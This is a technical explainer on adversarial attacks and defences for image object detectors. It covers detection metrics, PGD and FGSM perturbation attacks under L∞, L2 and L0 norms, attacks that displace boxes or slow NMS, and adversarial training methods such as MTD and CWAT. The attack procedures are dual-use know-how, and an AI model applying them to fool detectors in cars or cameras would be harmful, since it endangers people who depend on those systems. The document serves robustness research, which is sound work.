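# Defending object detectors against adversarial perturbations under different norms and budgets

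## What does it mean to attack or defend an object detector?

An object detector is a machine-learning model that takes an image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "car" or "person" and a confidence score. Self-driving cars, robots and surveillance systems use detectors to locate objects. An adversarial attack on a detector is a change to the image computed to make that list wrong. Some attacks alter every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice, while others place a conspicuous printed patch in the scene. A defence is any method that keeps the list mostly right despite the attack. Researchers developed most of these ideas for image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, and then adapted them to detectors, where nearly every step is more complicated.

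### From an image to a list of boxes

*On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (Li, Chen and Hu, 2023) divides a modern detector into two parts. The backbone turns the image into features, which are coarse grids of numbers where each cell summarises one area of the picture. The remaining layers, called the detection modules, turn the features into boxes and scores. Developers usually pre-train the backbone on a large image-classification dataset and then train the whole detector on images with labelled boxes.

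*SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) introduced a one-stage detector of the same name, which predicts classes and boxes in a single pass. On a 300 × 300 pixel image, it starts from 8,732 default boxes with fixed positions, sizes and shapes. For each default box, the network outputs a score for every class and four numbers that shift and stretch the box to fit the object better. Most default boxes cover only background, and SSD discards any box with a confidence below 0.01.

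Many near-duplicates remain because one dog will fill several overlapping default boxes. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes them. Within each class, it keeps the most confident box, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the most confident remaining box until none are left to check. SSD then keeps the 200 best detections in the image.

A two-stage detector first proposes regions that may hold an object, then classifies and refines them. The standard example is *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015). Its proposal network starts from roughly 20,000 reference boxes on a 1000 × 600 image, and NMS leaves about 2,000 proposals for the second stage. A transformer detector such as DETR, from *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020), outputs a fixed number of predictions all at once, most of them "no object". Training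 pairs each true object with exactly one prediction, so DETR doesn't need NMS to remove duplicates. Some convolutional detectors now also run without NMS. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, present one from the widely used YOLO family, but note that most convolutional detectors still depend on NMS. Whether a detector uses NMS matters because attackers can exploit it directly.

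### How to tell whether a detection is right

A predicted box almost never matches the true one exactly. The usual measure of fit is intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box is 100 × 100 pixels and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels too far to the right. They overlap on 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and together cover 20,000 − 8,000 = 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67. If the predicted box is 40 pixels off, the IoU falls to 6,000 / 14,000, or 0.43. Only the first prediction meets the common requirement that a detection have an IoU of at least 0.5.

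Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the true objects that it finds. If the test images contain ten cars, and the detector outputs eight car boxes of which six are correct, precision is 6/8 and recall is 6/10. Lowering the confidence threshold keeps more boxes, which tends to raise recall and lower precision. Sweeping the threshold from high to low gives a curve of precision as a function of recall (*Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection*, 2018). Average precision (AP) is approximately the area under this curve. AP50 is AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, averaged over the classes.

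COCO, a large detection dataset with its own scoring rules, asks for tighter boxes. Its main score averages AP over ten IoU thresholds:

$$\text{AP}_{50\text{-}95} = \frac{1}{10}\left(\text{AP}_{50} + \text{AP}_{55} + \dots + \text{AP}_{95}\right)$$

The box that was 20 pixels off counts as correct at four of the ten thresholds and wrong at the other six. The COCO average can never exceed AP50, as *DART* (2024) points out, and the gap is often large. Liu and colleagues' bigger SSD model, trained on COCO, reached 46.5 AP50 but only 26.8 on the COCO average. The same architecture scored 76.8 AP50 on PASCAL VOC, an older dataset with 20 classes, so a 27 in one paper and a 77 in another may describe the same detector design. There are also smaller differences in scoring. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) notes that the 2007 PASCAL VOC challenge sampled the precision-recall curve at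 11 points, whereas COCO samples it at 101.

That paper also criticizes AP for being insensitive to the confidence scores themselves. AP depends on how the scores rank the detections. An attack that lowered every score but kept the order would leave AP unchanged, yet a car whose software ignores boxes below a fixed confidence could miss every object. Most work on robust detectors still reports AP, and "clean AP" means AP on unattacked images.

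### What the attacker computes

Training a detector means adjusting its parameters to make a loss small, where the loss is a number that grows with the detector's mistakes. For an image with K labelled objects, Li and colleagues write the detection loss as

$$L_d = L_{cls} + L_{reg} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell_{cls}(\hat{y}_i, y_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{K} \ell_{reg}(\hat{b}_i, b_i)$$

Here y and b are the true class and box, and the hats mark the detector's predictions. The class term is typically cross-entropy, which is large when the detector gives the true class a low probability. The regression term measures how far the predicted coordinates are from the true ones. SSD, Faster R-CNN and DETR all use versions of this sum, with different weights and box terms. Many detectors add a third term for "objectness", the estimate of whether a box contains anything (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarking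 Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*).

An attacker turns the procedure around. The parameters θ stay fixed, and the attacker looks for a perturbation δ of the image x that makes the loss as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, and y now stands for all the true labels and boxes. Without a limit on δ the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could paint the whole image black. Most of this literature defines S by a norm, which measures the size of δ, and a budget ε, which is the largest size allowed.

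Nobody can solve this maximisation exactly for a realistic network, so attackers search. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it forward as close to the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. When the budget limits the change to each single pixel value, PGD goes like this:

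1. Start from the clean image, often with a random perturbation inside the budget.
2. Run the image through the detector and compute the loss against the true labels and boxes.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which tells the attacker for each pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
4. Move every pixel value by a small step α in the direction that increases the loss.
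5. Wherever the total change now exceeds ε, cut it back to ε, and keep all values within the valid range from 0 to 255.
6. Return to step 2 and repeat a fixed number of times.

In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are

$$\delta_{t+1} = \text{clip}_\varepsilon\left(\delta_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\right)$$

Li and colleagues run 20 such steps with ε = 8 and a step size of α = ε/4 = 2, the most damaging of the four step sizes they tried. A pixel value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and four steps in one direction reach the limit. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε.

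Someone attacking a detector has to choose which loss to raise. A classification attack (A_cls) maximises only the class term, and a regression attack (A_reg) only the box term. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, found that each attack harms both tasks. When they attacked an ordinary detector with one gradient step at ε = 8, either attack lowered both the accuracy of the labels and the average IoU of the boxes. They attribute this to the backbone that both tasks share and to NMS, which uses scores and coordinates together to decide which boxes survive. Since they took these measurements before NMS, the shared backbone must explain most of this result.

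Either attack alone can destroy most of an undefended detector's accuracy. In Li and colleagues' tests on PASCAL VOC, SSD's AP50 fell from 76.2 on clean images to 1.3 under A_cls and 5.3 under A_reg. Faster R-CNN's fell from 80.4 to 0.1 and 0.2, respectively.

### What counts as success

An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label, but Winter and colleagues observe that an attack on a detector can succeed in several ways, which they sort by outcome. The attacker may make the detector miss an object, report one that is not there, or give a real object the wrong label. Many attacks don't aim for a specific outcome and produce some mixture of these.

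Displacement is a subtler outcome. ShiftAttack finds candidate boxes that fit an object badly and raises their confidence. NMS then keeps the bad box and deletes the good one, so the detector still reports the object, but in the wrong place.

Unlike the other attacks, one that slows inference can leave the list of detections largely intact. In *Phantom Sponges*, Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022) computed a single perturbation that works across many images, adding phantom objects that overload NMS while preserving the detection of the real ones. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, explain that the computation in common NMS implementations grows roughly with the square of the number of candidate boxes, so ten times the boxes can mean about a hundred times the comparisons. A correct detection that arrives late may be useless to a car that must brake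 in time. A cap on final detections, like SSD's 200, does not help by itself because it applies after the comparisons, so the cap has to limit the boxes that enter NMS. This attack cannot increase the number of boxes in DETR, which makes a fixed number of predictions and does not use NMS.

Detectors give an attacker more openings than classifiers do, partly because they have many more outputs. For the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC, SSD computes more than 200,000 output values per image, while a classifier would compute 20. An attack can make the detector miss any object, mislabel it or put its box in the wrong place, and can make it report a false object anywhere in the background. A defense that works against one kind of failure may not work against another.

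Not every attack on a detector is easier than an attack on a classifier. To hide a particular pedestrian, an attacker has to suppress every candidate box that covers that person, and SSD is trained to give high scores to several overlapping boxes for the same object. An attacker who will accept any error benefits most from the extra ways to attack a detector.

How hard it is to attack or defend a detector also depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the complete model, including its parameters, and can compute exact gradients, as PGD requires. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most send images to the model and see its outputs. Black-box attackers commonly compute the perturbation on a surrogate, a different detector to which they have full access, and hope that it transfers to the target. Grey-box attacks lie in between; for example, the attacker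 might know the architecture but not the parameters. An adaptive attack also takes the defence into account. If the defender blurs every image before detection, an adaptive attacker computes the gradient through the blur as well. A claim that a detector is "robust" means little without a threat model, which is a full statement of what the attacker may change, by how much, with what knowledge and for what purpose.

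### What a defender can do

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which means training the model on attacked images and generating them as training proceeds. Mądry and colleagues expressed it as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack described earlier, which finds the allowed perturbation that increases the loss most for each training image. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed images, averaged over the data. In practice, for each batch of images, the defender runs PGD or a faster attack against the current parameters, then updates the parameters on the attacked images. Each PGD step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so a 20-step attack makes training take about twenty times as much computation.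 Li and colleagues explain that moving from classifiers to detectors means replacing the classification loss with the detection loss L_d. This again raises the question of which part of the loss the inner attack should maximise.

If the inner maximum in the formula is small for some image, no perturbation in S can do much damage to it. But PGD finds a bad perturbation and may miss a worse one. Mądry and colleagues had evidence that this is rare. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. However, they were working with classifiers on small images, and they acknowledged that isolated worse cases could still exist. Even an exact solution would cover only the set S that the defender chose for training, so it would guarantee nothing against an attacker who uses a larger budget or a different norm.

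Researchers separate empirical defences from certified ones. An empirical defence, such as adversarial training, has performed well against the attacks tried on it. Its AP under those attacks is an upper bound on its worst-case AP, because a stronger attack within the same budget could lower it. A certified defence comes with a proof that some property of the output holds for every perturbation in a stated set. A certified figure is therefore a lower bound on worst-case performance, and it can be lower than an empirical figure simply because the bound is loose.

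Two other types of defence usually count as empirical. Input filtering is meant to remove the perturbation before the detector processes the image, for example with JPEG compression or a network trained to reconstruct a clean version. Attack detection is meant to recognise and reject manipulated images, for instance when an object does not fit its surroundings.

For detectors, most evidence is empirical. Li and colleagues wrote in 2023 that certified methods worked only against very small perturbations, and *LipSSD* (2026) still describes certified defences for object detection as at an early stage.

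## What do the norm and the budget limit?

An attacker can change up to 270,000 values in a 300 × 300 colour image, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A norm measures the size of the whole perturbation as a single number, and the budget ε is the largest size allowed. Perturbations of the same size can look very different, and which of two perturbations is larger can depend on the norm, so a budget is meaningful only when its norm is specified.

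### Four measures of size

From here on, pixel values run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), so a change of 8 on the 0–255 scale becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. Papers use both scales. Let d be the number of values in the image and δᵢ the change to the i-th value. The four usual sizes are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \quad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \quad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \quad \|\delta\|_0 = \#\{i : \delta_i \neq 0\}$$

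The L∞ size of a perturbation is the largest change it makes to any one value in the image. An attacker with an L∞ budget of ε can change every value, but none by more than ε.

The L2 size of a perturbation is its ordinary Euclidean length, and the square of that length is its energy. An L2 budget limits the total energy, which the attacker can spread thinly over the image or concentrate in a few pixels. Squaring makes large changes count for more, so changing one value by 0.5 takes as much energy as changing 25 values by 0.1. The L1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, so one change of 0.5 uses only as much of an L1 budget as five changes of 0.1.

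The L0 size counts the changed values and ignores how far each one moved. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves its L0 size the same, but the literature treats it as one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead count pixels, treating a pixel as changed if any of its three colours differs. An L0 budget typically allows a few strong changes, limited in strength only by the valid range from 0 to 1. In the theoretical setting of *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), changing just one entry can cause a large error if the size of the change is unlimited.

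A patch attack resembles an L0 attack with a constraint on shape. The attacker can set the pixels within a region of limited area, usually a square or a disc, to any value, but can't change the rest of the image. Some attacks on detectors fall between the two. Winter and colleagues describe one that perturbs a small number of pixels along an object's contour, and another that spreads its patch into a thin grid.

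Here are the sizes of four changes to a 300 × 300 colour image:

| Change | Pixels changed (L0) | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 90,000 | 8,471 | 16.3 | 0.031 |
| A patch on 1% of the pixels turns from black to white | 900 | 2,700 | 52.0 | 1 |
| The whole image brightens by 0.1 | 90,000 | 27,000 | 52.0 | 0.1 |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 1 | 3 | 1.7 | 1 |

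The patch is more than three times as large as the faint change when measured in L2, but less than a third as large in L1. The patch could cover a whole traffic sign, yet it has the same L2 size as the slight brightening, which would not bother anyone.

### How the balls fit together

The ball of radius ε is the set of all perturbations whose size is at most ε. To compare the L∞ and L2 balls, suppose that no value changes by more than ε. Each of the d squared changes is then at most ε², so

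$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \sqrt{d\,\varepsilon^2} = \varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

The L∞ ball of radius ε fits inside the L2 ball of radius ε√d and touches that ball's surface only where every value changes by the full ε. Equivalently, the L2 ball of radius r contains the L∞ ball of radius r/√d.

In the other direction, the largest single change can never exceed the Euclidean length, because the sum of squares includes its square. A similar argument links L2 to L1, which gives two chains of inequalities:

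$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 \le \|\delta\|_1 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_2$$

For the 300 × 300 image, d is 270,000 and √d is about 520, so an L∞ budget of 8/255 permits an L2 size of up to 0.0314 × 520 ≈ 16.3. A perturbation drawn uniformly at random from the L∞ ball is smaller, about 9.4. The L2 ball of radius 16.3 contains the whole L∞ ball and many other perturbations, including some that change 88 pixels from black to white.

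The largest L2 ball that fits inside the L∞ ball of 8/255 has a radius of only 0.031, since an L2 attacker may put the entire budget into one value. A proof that a detector withstands every L∞ perturbation up to 8/255 therefore guarantees, by itself, robustness to L2 perturbations only up to 0.031. This is 520 times less than 16.3, the largest L2 norm in the L∞ ball. The same factor applies in the other direction, so a proof for L2 perturbations up to 3 covers L∞ perturbations up to 3/520, or about 1.5/255.

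A patch on 1% of the pixels changes 2,700 values by up to 1 each, so its L2 size can reach √2,700 ≈ 52. Against a mid-grey background the maximum is half that, because no value can change by more than 0.5. An L∞ ball needs a radius of 1 to contain every such patch on every image, and a ball that large contains every possible image.

### The conversion depends on resolution

The factor √d grows in proportion to the image's side length. Doubling an image's width and height by repeating each pixel, and doing the same to the perturbation, leaves the perturbation's L∞ size unchanged, doubles its L2 size, and quadruples its L1 and L0 sizes. The next table converts two fixed budgets at several resolutions.

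| Image size | d | Largest L2 size within L∞ 8/255 | L∞ ball inside L2 radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 1.7 | 13.8/255 |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 2.0/255 |
| 300 × 300 | 270,000 | 16.3 | 1.5/255 |
| 1000 × 600 | 1,800,000 | 42.1 | 0.6/255 |
| 1024 × 1024 | 3,145,728 | 55.6 | 0.4/255 |

An L2 budget that seems large for a small classifier can be tiny for a detector. *LipSSD*, which limits a detector's sensitivity by design, reports tests with L2 budgets of 3 and 5 on 300 × 300 images from PASCAL VOC, and of 1 and 3 on 1024 × 1024 images of roads and runways. If the attacker spreads a budget of 3 evenly across the image, the change to each pixel is 3.4 times smaller at the higher resolution. Matching the per-pixel change at 300 × 300 would require a budget of about 10 on the larger images.

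A budget of 1 spread evenly over a 1024 × 1024 image changes each value by 0.14 of a grey level (one step on the 0–255 scale). Saving the result as an ordinary 8-bit file would round these changes to zero. An attacker who has to deliver such a file must change values by whole grey levels, so they can alter at most 65,025 of the 3.1 million values, about 2%. This restriction doesn't apply to an attack that feeds unrounded numbers directly to the network.

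### The norm changes the best attack

For a small perturbation, the loss changes almost linearly:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The attacker wants to make the sum as large as possible within the budget, and the best way to do this depends on the norm.

Under L∞, each value has its own limit, so the attacker can treat every term separately. The attacker gains most by changing each value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. Each term then contributes ε|gᵢ|, for a total gain of ε‖g‖₁. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derived FGSM this way.

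An L2 budget limits the total squared change across all values. The first-order gain is largest, at ε‖g‖₂, when the perturbation points in the same direction as the gradient, δ = εg/‖g‖₂. Values with steep gradients therefore change the most, and those with flat gradients change very little. Under L1, the best first-order perturbation spends the whole budget on the value with the steepest gradient, for a gain of ε‖g‖∞, unless that value reaches the end of its range first.

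Suppose an image has only two values, the loss gradient is (3, −4), the budget is 1, and the pixel range doesn't limit the step. The best L∞ step is (1, −1), which raises the loss by 7. The best L2 step is (0.6, −0.8), which raises it by 5, and the best L1 step is (0, −1), which raises it by 4.

The linear approximation holds only nearby, so PGD repeats the step. The L2 version replaces the sign with the normalised gradient:

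$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \text{then } \delta \leftarrow \frac{\varepsilon\,\delta}{\|\delta\|_2} \text{ if } \|\delta\|_2 > \varepsilon$$

The L2 attack scales down the whole perturbation when its L2 norm exceeds the budget, whereas the L∞ attack clips each value separately. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists the single-step L2 attack as the "Fast Gradient L2" method.

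High dimension helps the attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that if the average gradient magnitude is m, the L∞ gain in loss is εmd, which grows with the number of values d even though no single change gets any bigger. Thousands of invisible changes add up because they all push the loss in the same direction, whereas the effects of random noise mostly cancel out. In *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2018) found that Gaussian noise lowered Faster R-CNN's AP50 from 59.2 to 58.7, while their R-AP attack lowered it to 5.1.

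The choice of norm matters most when the gradient is concentrated in a small part of the image. An L2 ball of radius ε√d is just large enough to contain the L∞ ball of radius ε. Attackers with these two budgets gain equally if every value has a gradient of the same magnitude, but the L2 attacker gains ten times as much if only 1% of the values have that gradient magnitude and the rest have none, because the L∞ attacker cannot move unused budget from the other 99%. An attacker trying to hide one small object in a large image may well face a gradient this concentrated.

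### Why adversarial training uses L∞ and many guarantees use L2

Winter and colleagues call the L∞ ball the most prevalent choice in attacks on detectors. It is popular partly because it is convenient. Mądry and colleagues chose sign steps because they make the step size simpler to set, whatever the image or the scale of the loss, and Zhang and Wang likewise used the sign "for normalization and efficiency". A normalised L2 step also has a fixed length, so sign steps are only modestly more convenient. For detectors, it matters more that an L∞ budget allows the same per-pixel change at every resolution. A new defence that uses the usual norm is also easier to compare with older ones.

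L2 is mathematically convenient for defenses that provide guarantees. Randomized smoothing, for example, runs a model on many noisy copies of an image and combines the outputs. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so how much an attacker can shift the distribution of noisy images depends only on the perturbation's Euclidean (L2) length relative to the strength of the noise, which allows a simple guarantee for L2.

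For L∞ the guarantee weakens quickly as images get larger. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that any noise distribution that protects every possible base classifier up to an L∞ radius ε must have a variance that grows at least in proportion to dε² for 99% of the pixels. The typical noise on each value therefore grows at least in proportion to ε√d. For a 300 × 300 image and a radius of 8/255, ε√d is 16.3, apart from a factor that depends on how far the top class leads the runner-up. The full range from black to white is only 1, so this much noise would obscure the image. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) found that Gaussian noise has essentially the best possible dependence on d among methods that add independent noise to each value, so for these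 methods the factor of √d in the conversion isn't just the result of a loose inequality.

Spectral bounds limit how strongly each layer of a network can amplify a perturbation. A linear layer with weight matrix W satisfies

$$\|W\delta\|_2 \le \sigma_{\max}(W)\,\|\delta\|_2$$

where σ_max, the spectral norm, is the largest singular value of W. If it is at most 1 for every layer, and the steps between layers don't stretch distances either, no L2 perturbation can grow on its way through the network. The spectral norm says less about L∞. Rotating the vector (1, 1) by 45 degrees leaves its L2 length at 1.41, but raises its L∞ size from 1 to 1.41. *LipSSD* tests its detectors under L2 attacks because its constraint is an L2 constraint.

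### Where 8/255 and 4/255 came from

Goodfellow and colleagues gave an early argument for small L∞ budgets. An 8-bit image discards any difference below 1/255, so a model should not change its output when every value changes by less than that. This argument justifies a budget of about 1/255, which can be enough to fool a classifier. Carlini and Wagner made a network trained on ImageNet, a large classification dataset, misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Choosing a budget between 1/255 and 0.5 is a matter of judgement. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey.

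The number 8 was already in use for classifiers before it reached detectors. Mądry and colleagues trained and tested at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 images. Zhang and Wang used the same number for detectors on PASCAL VOC, along with PGD, but they gave a different reason for it. They wrote that a budget of 8 roughly corresponds to a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of 30 decibels, and took that figure from R-AP. PSNR is a standard measure of image quality:

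$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\|\delta\|_2^2/d}$$

If every value changes by exactly 8/255, the PSNR is 30.1 decibels. Li, Tian and colleagues chose 30 as the floor for R-AP because lossy image compression typically yields 30 to 50 decibels. A PSNR floor is equivalent to an L2 budget, and for a 300 × 300 image, a floor of 30 decibels corresponds to an L2 radius of 16.4. R-AP computes PSNR on brightness alone, so the match is approximate for colour changes. Zhang and Wang in effect replaced this L2 ball with the largest L∞ ball that fits inside it.

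Thirty decibels is at the low-quality end of the range for compression, so such a perturbation will probably be visible. Zhang and Wang described the changes at a budget of 8 as noticeable but not very severe, and considered that budget large enough while keeping a reasonable resemblance to the original. A budget of 8 is also far more than an attacker needs against an ordinary detector, since a budget of 2 cut their undefended model's AP50 from about 72 to about 4.

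Later work kept the budget of 8 (out of 255). Chen, Kung and Chen (2021) used it to attack SSD in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, and Li, Chen and Hu used it in their tests on PASCAL VOC. On COCO, Li, Chen and Hu switched to 4/255, "following the common attack setting on ImageNet". Zhang and Wang had used 8 on COCO, so budgets may differ by a factor of two between papers on that dataset. Neither budget is based on a study of what someone attacking a car or a security camera could do.

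### Do small balls describe real attackers?

*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls the norm-ball setting a "toy game" that is useful for basic research because its rules are clear and defenders find it extremely hard to win. The norm ball also helps testers determine the right answer for an altered image, which they need to score a model. If ε is small enough that the content stays the same, the label of the clean image still applies.

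For detectors, this last assumption can fail under L2. Suppose a small object differs from its background by 0.2 in every colour value. An attacker can erase it by painting in the background, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the squared L2 norm for each value changed. An L2 budget of 5 allows a squared norm of 25, enough to change 625 values, or about 208 pixels. The attacker can therefore completely erase an object 14 pixels wide and 14 pixels tall, leaving nothing for any detector to find. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by only 0.031, well short of the 0.2 required.

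A more basic objection is that real attackers seldom need to keep their changes small. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that most papers on defences study abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern. They sort attackers by what each may submit. The most constrained attacker is given an image and must make changes that no human could detect. Others only have to preserve the image's content or avoid looking suspicious, and some can submit anything.

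Gilmer and colleagues' example of a content-preserving attack is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright filter. Streamers crop the video or re-film a television screen, and viewers happily accept the result. These changes are very large under every norm in this section. Gilmer and colleagues also question whether there is always a starting image. Someone who puts on a disguise before walking past a camera has no "clean" picture to stay close to, since the defender never saw the undisguised face.

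The objection applies to most uses of detectors. To change every pixel by up to 8/255, an attacker needs access to the image after it is taken, and anyone with that access could often substitute a different image. An attacker in the street can alter objects but not individual pixels, so a printed patch is a better model of that attack. People who upload their own pictures to a site that scans them control every pixel, but like the boxing streamer, they rarely need the changes to be invisible.

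Norm balls are also a poor model of similarity. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) accepts them as a natural starting point but criticises them for measuring threat the same way in every direction and for every image. The brightened image and the white patch above illustrate the first problem, since they have the same L2 size. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training against models of natural variation, such as changes in lighting or weather. These changes are easy to see and fall well outside the usual norm balls.

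The best argument for using small norm balls is that robustness within them is a minimum requirement. An attacker who can make large digital changes can normally make small ones too, so a detector that fails at 8/255 also fails against the stronger attacker. Mądry and colleagues describe robustness to well-defined sets like these as a stepping stone towards fully resistant models. But it doesn't guarantee robustness to other attacks, since a detector could withstand every L∞ perturbation up to 8/255 and still miss a pedestrian who carries a printed patch.

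## How are detectors trained on adversarial examples, and did the first results hold up?

Between 2019 and 2022, three research teams adapted adversarial training from classifiers to object detectors, and each claimed to improve on earlier work. All three tested the SSD detector on PASCAL VOC and COCO with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The first two methods, MTD and CWAT, made detectors moderately robust but lowered clean AP50 on PASCAL VOC by more than 20 points. The third, RobustDet, seemed to avoid most of that loss. But when Li and colleagues attacked it with smaller steps, its AP50 fell below that of a detector with no defence. These methods are now outdated, but recent papers still repeat some of the original claims.

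The baseline for MTD, CWAT and RobustDet is plain adversarial training, in which the inner attack maximises the whole detection loss, the sum of the class and box terms. MTD and CWAT change that attack, while RobustDet changes the network.

### MTD trains on the more damaging of two attacks

Zhang and Wang suspected that the class loss and the box loss interfere with each other. They computed the gradient of each loss with respect to the pixels and found that the gradients differed in size and often in direction. They also attacked one image many times from random starting points, using the class loss for some attacks and the box loss for others, and plotted the resulting images in two dimensions. The two groups overlapped, but each also covered a large region that the other did not.

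Suppose an image has two values, and each can change by at most 1. The class loss has gradient (3, −1) and the box loss has gradient (−1, 2). The sum is (2, 1), so an attack on both losses together raises both values by 1. To first order, this adds 2 to the class loss and 1 to the box loss. An attack on the class loss alone would change the values by (1, −1), adding 4 to the class loss but subtracting 3 from the box loss. The combined attack therefore does less damage to the labels than an attack on the class loss alone could.

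MTD, short for multi-task domain, avoids the compromise by running two separate attacks:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\bar{x} \in S_{cls} \cup S_{reg}} L(\theta, \bar{x})$$

Here S_cls contains the images within the budget that maximise the class loss, and S_reg contains those that maximise the box loss. In practice, training works like this:

1. Add a random perturbation within the budget to the image.
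2. From there, take one sign step of size ε that raises the class loss and, separately, one that raises the box loss. Clip both results to the budget.
3. Compute the total detection loss on each of the two images and keep the image with the higher loss.
4. Update the detector on that image.

Zhang and Wang trained SSD from scratch on about 16,000 PASCAL VOC images at 300 × 300 pixels and tested it on 4,952 others. Besides the classification and regression attacks, they used R-AP and DAG, an older attack that picks a wrong label for each object and pushes the detector towards it. Their AP50 results were:

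| Attack used in training | Clean | A_cls | A_reg | DAG | R-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Both losses together (plain) | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Class loss only | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Box loss only | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| The more damaging of the two (MTD) | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

MTD beat plain adversarial training in every column of the results table, by almost 11 points under the classification attack. On COCO, 20 steps of R-AP lowered the undefended SSD's score from 39.8 to 2.8 and the MTD version's from 27.8 to 16.5.

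The theory behind MTD is less convincing than these numbers. Plain adversarial training can pick any image within the budget, including every image in S_cls and S_reg. If defenders could solve the inner maximisation exactly, the plain attack would reach a total loss at least as high as MTD's. In the two-value example, the combined attack raises the total loss by 3, while MTD would keep the class attack, which raises it by only 1. So MTD's lead probably didn't come from a stronger attack on the total loss. It could have come from the single large steps, which make the linear approximation unreliable, or from an unusually weak plain baseline.

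### CWAT gives every class an equal say

Chen and colleagues saw a different problem with the combined loss. Because it sums the losses of many boxes, a single box with a very large loss or a class with many objects in the image can dominate the gradient. The attack then concentrates on a few objects and leaves others almost untouched, so a detector trained on such images learns little about defending the rest.

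Their class-wise attack deals with single boxes by capping each loss and with crowded classes by averaging within each class first:

$$L_{CWA} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j \in c}\left[\min(\ell_{cls,j}, \beta) + \min(\ell_{reg,j}, \beta)\right]$$

C is the number of classes in the image, n_c is the number of default boxes that match objects of class c, and the cap β is 6. If 18 default boxes match people and two match a dog, the dog's boxes get a tenth of the weight in an ordinary sum but half in this one. A cross-entropy loss of 6 means that the detector gives the true class a probability of about 0.25%. Once a box's loss exceeds the cap, the box contributes no gradient, so the attack shifts to objects that the detector still gets right.

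Class-wise adversarial training (CWAT) uses this weighted loss to compute the perturbation but the ordinary detection loss to update the detector. Chen and colleagues also offered a fast version that replays every batch four times and updates both the perturbation and the detector at each replay, instead of running a full attack before each update. They say this kind of training is 7 to 30 times faster.

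They trained SSD on 16,551 PASCAL VOC images and attacked it with ten PGD steps. Because Zhang and Wang had not published their code, they wrote their own version of MTD for comparison. Most of CWAT's gains over their fast version of MTD were small. On PASCAL VOC, CWAT reached 51.3 AP50 on clean images, 22.4 under the classification attack and 36.7 under the regression attack, compared with 46.6, 22.1 and 35.1 for fast MTD. On COCO, CWAT scored 23.7, 14.2 and 15.5, compared with 24.2, 13.0 and 13.4 for fast MTD.

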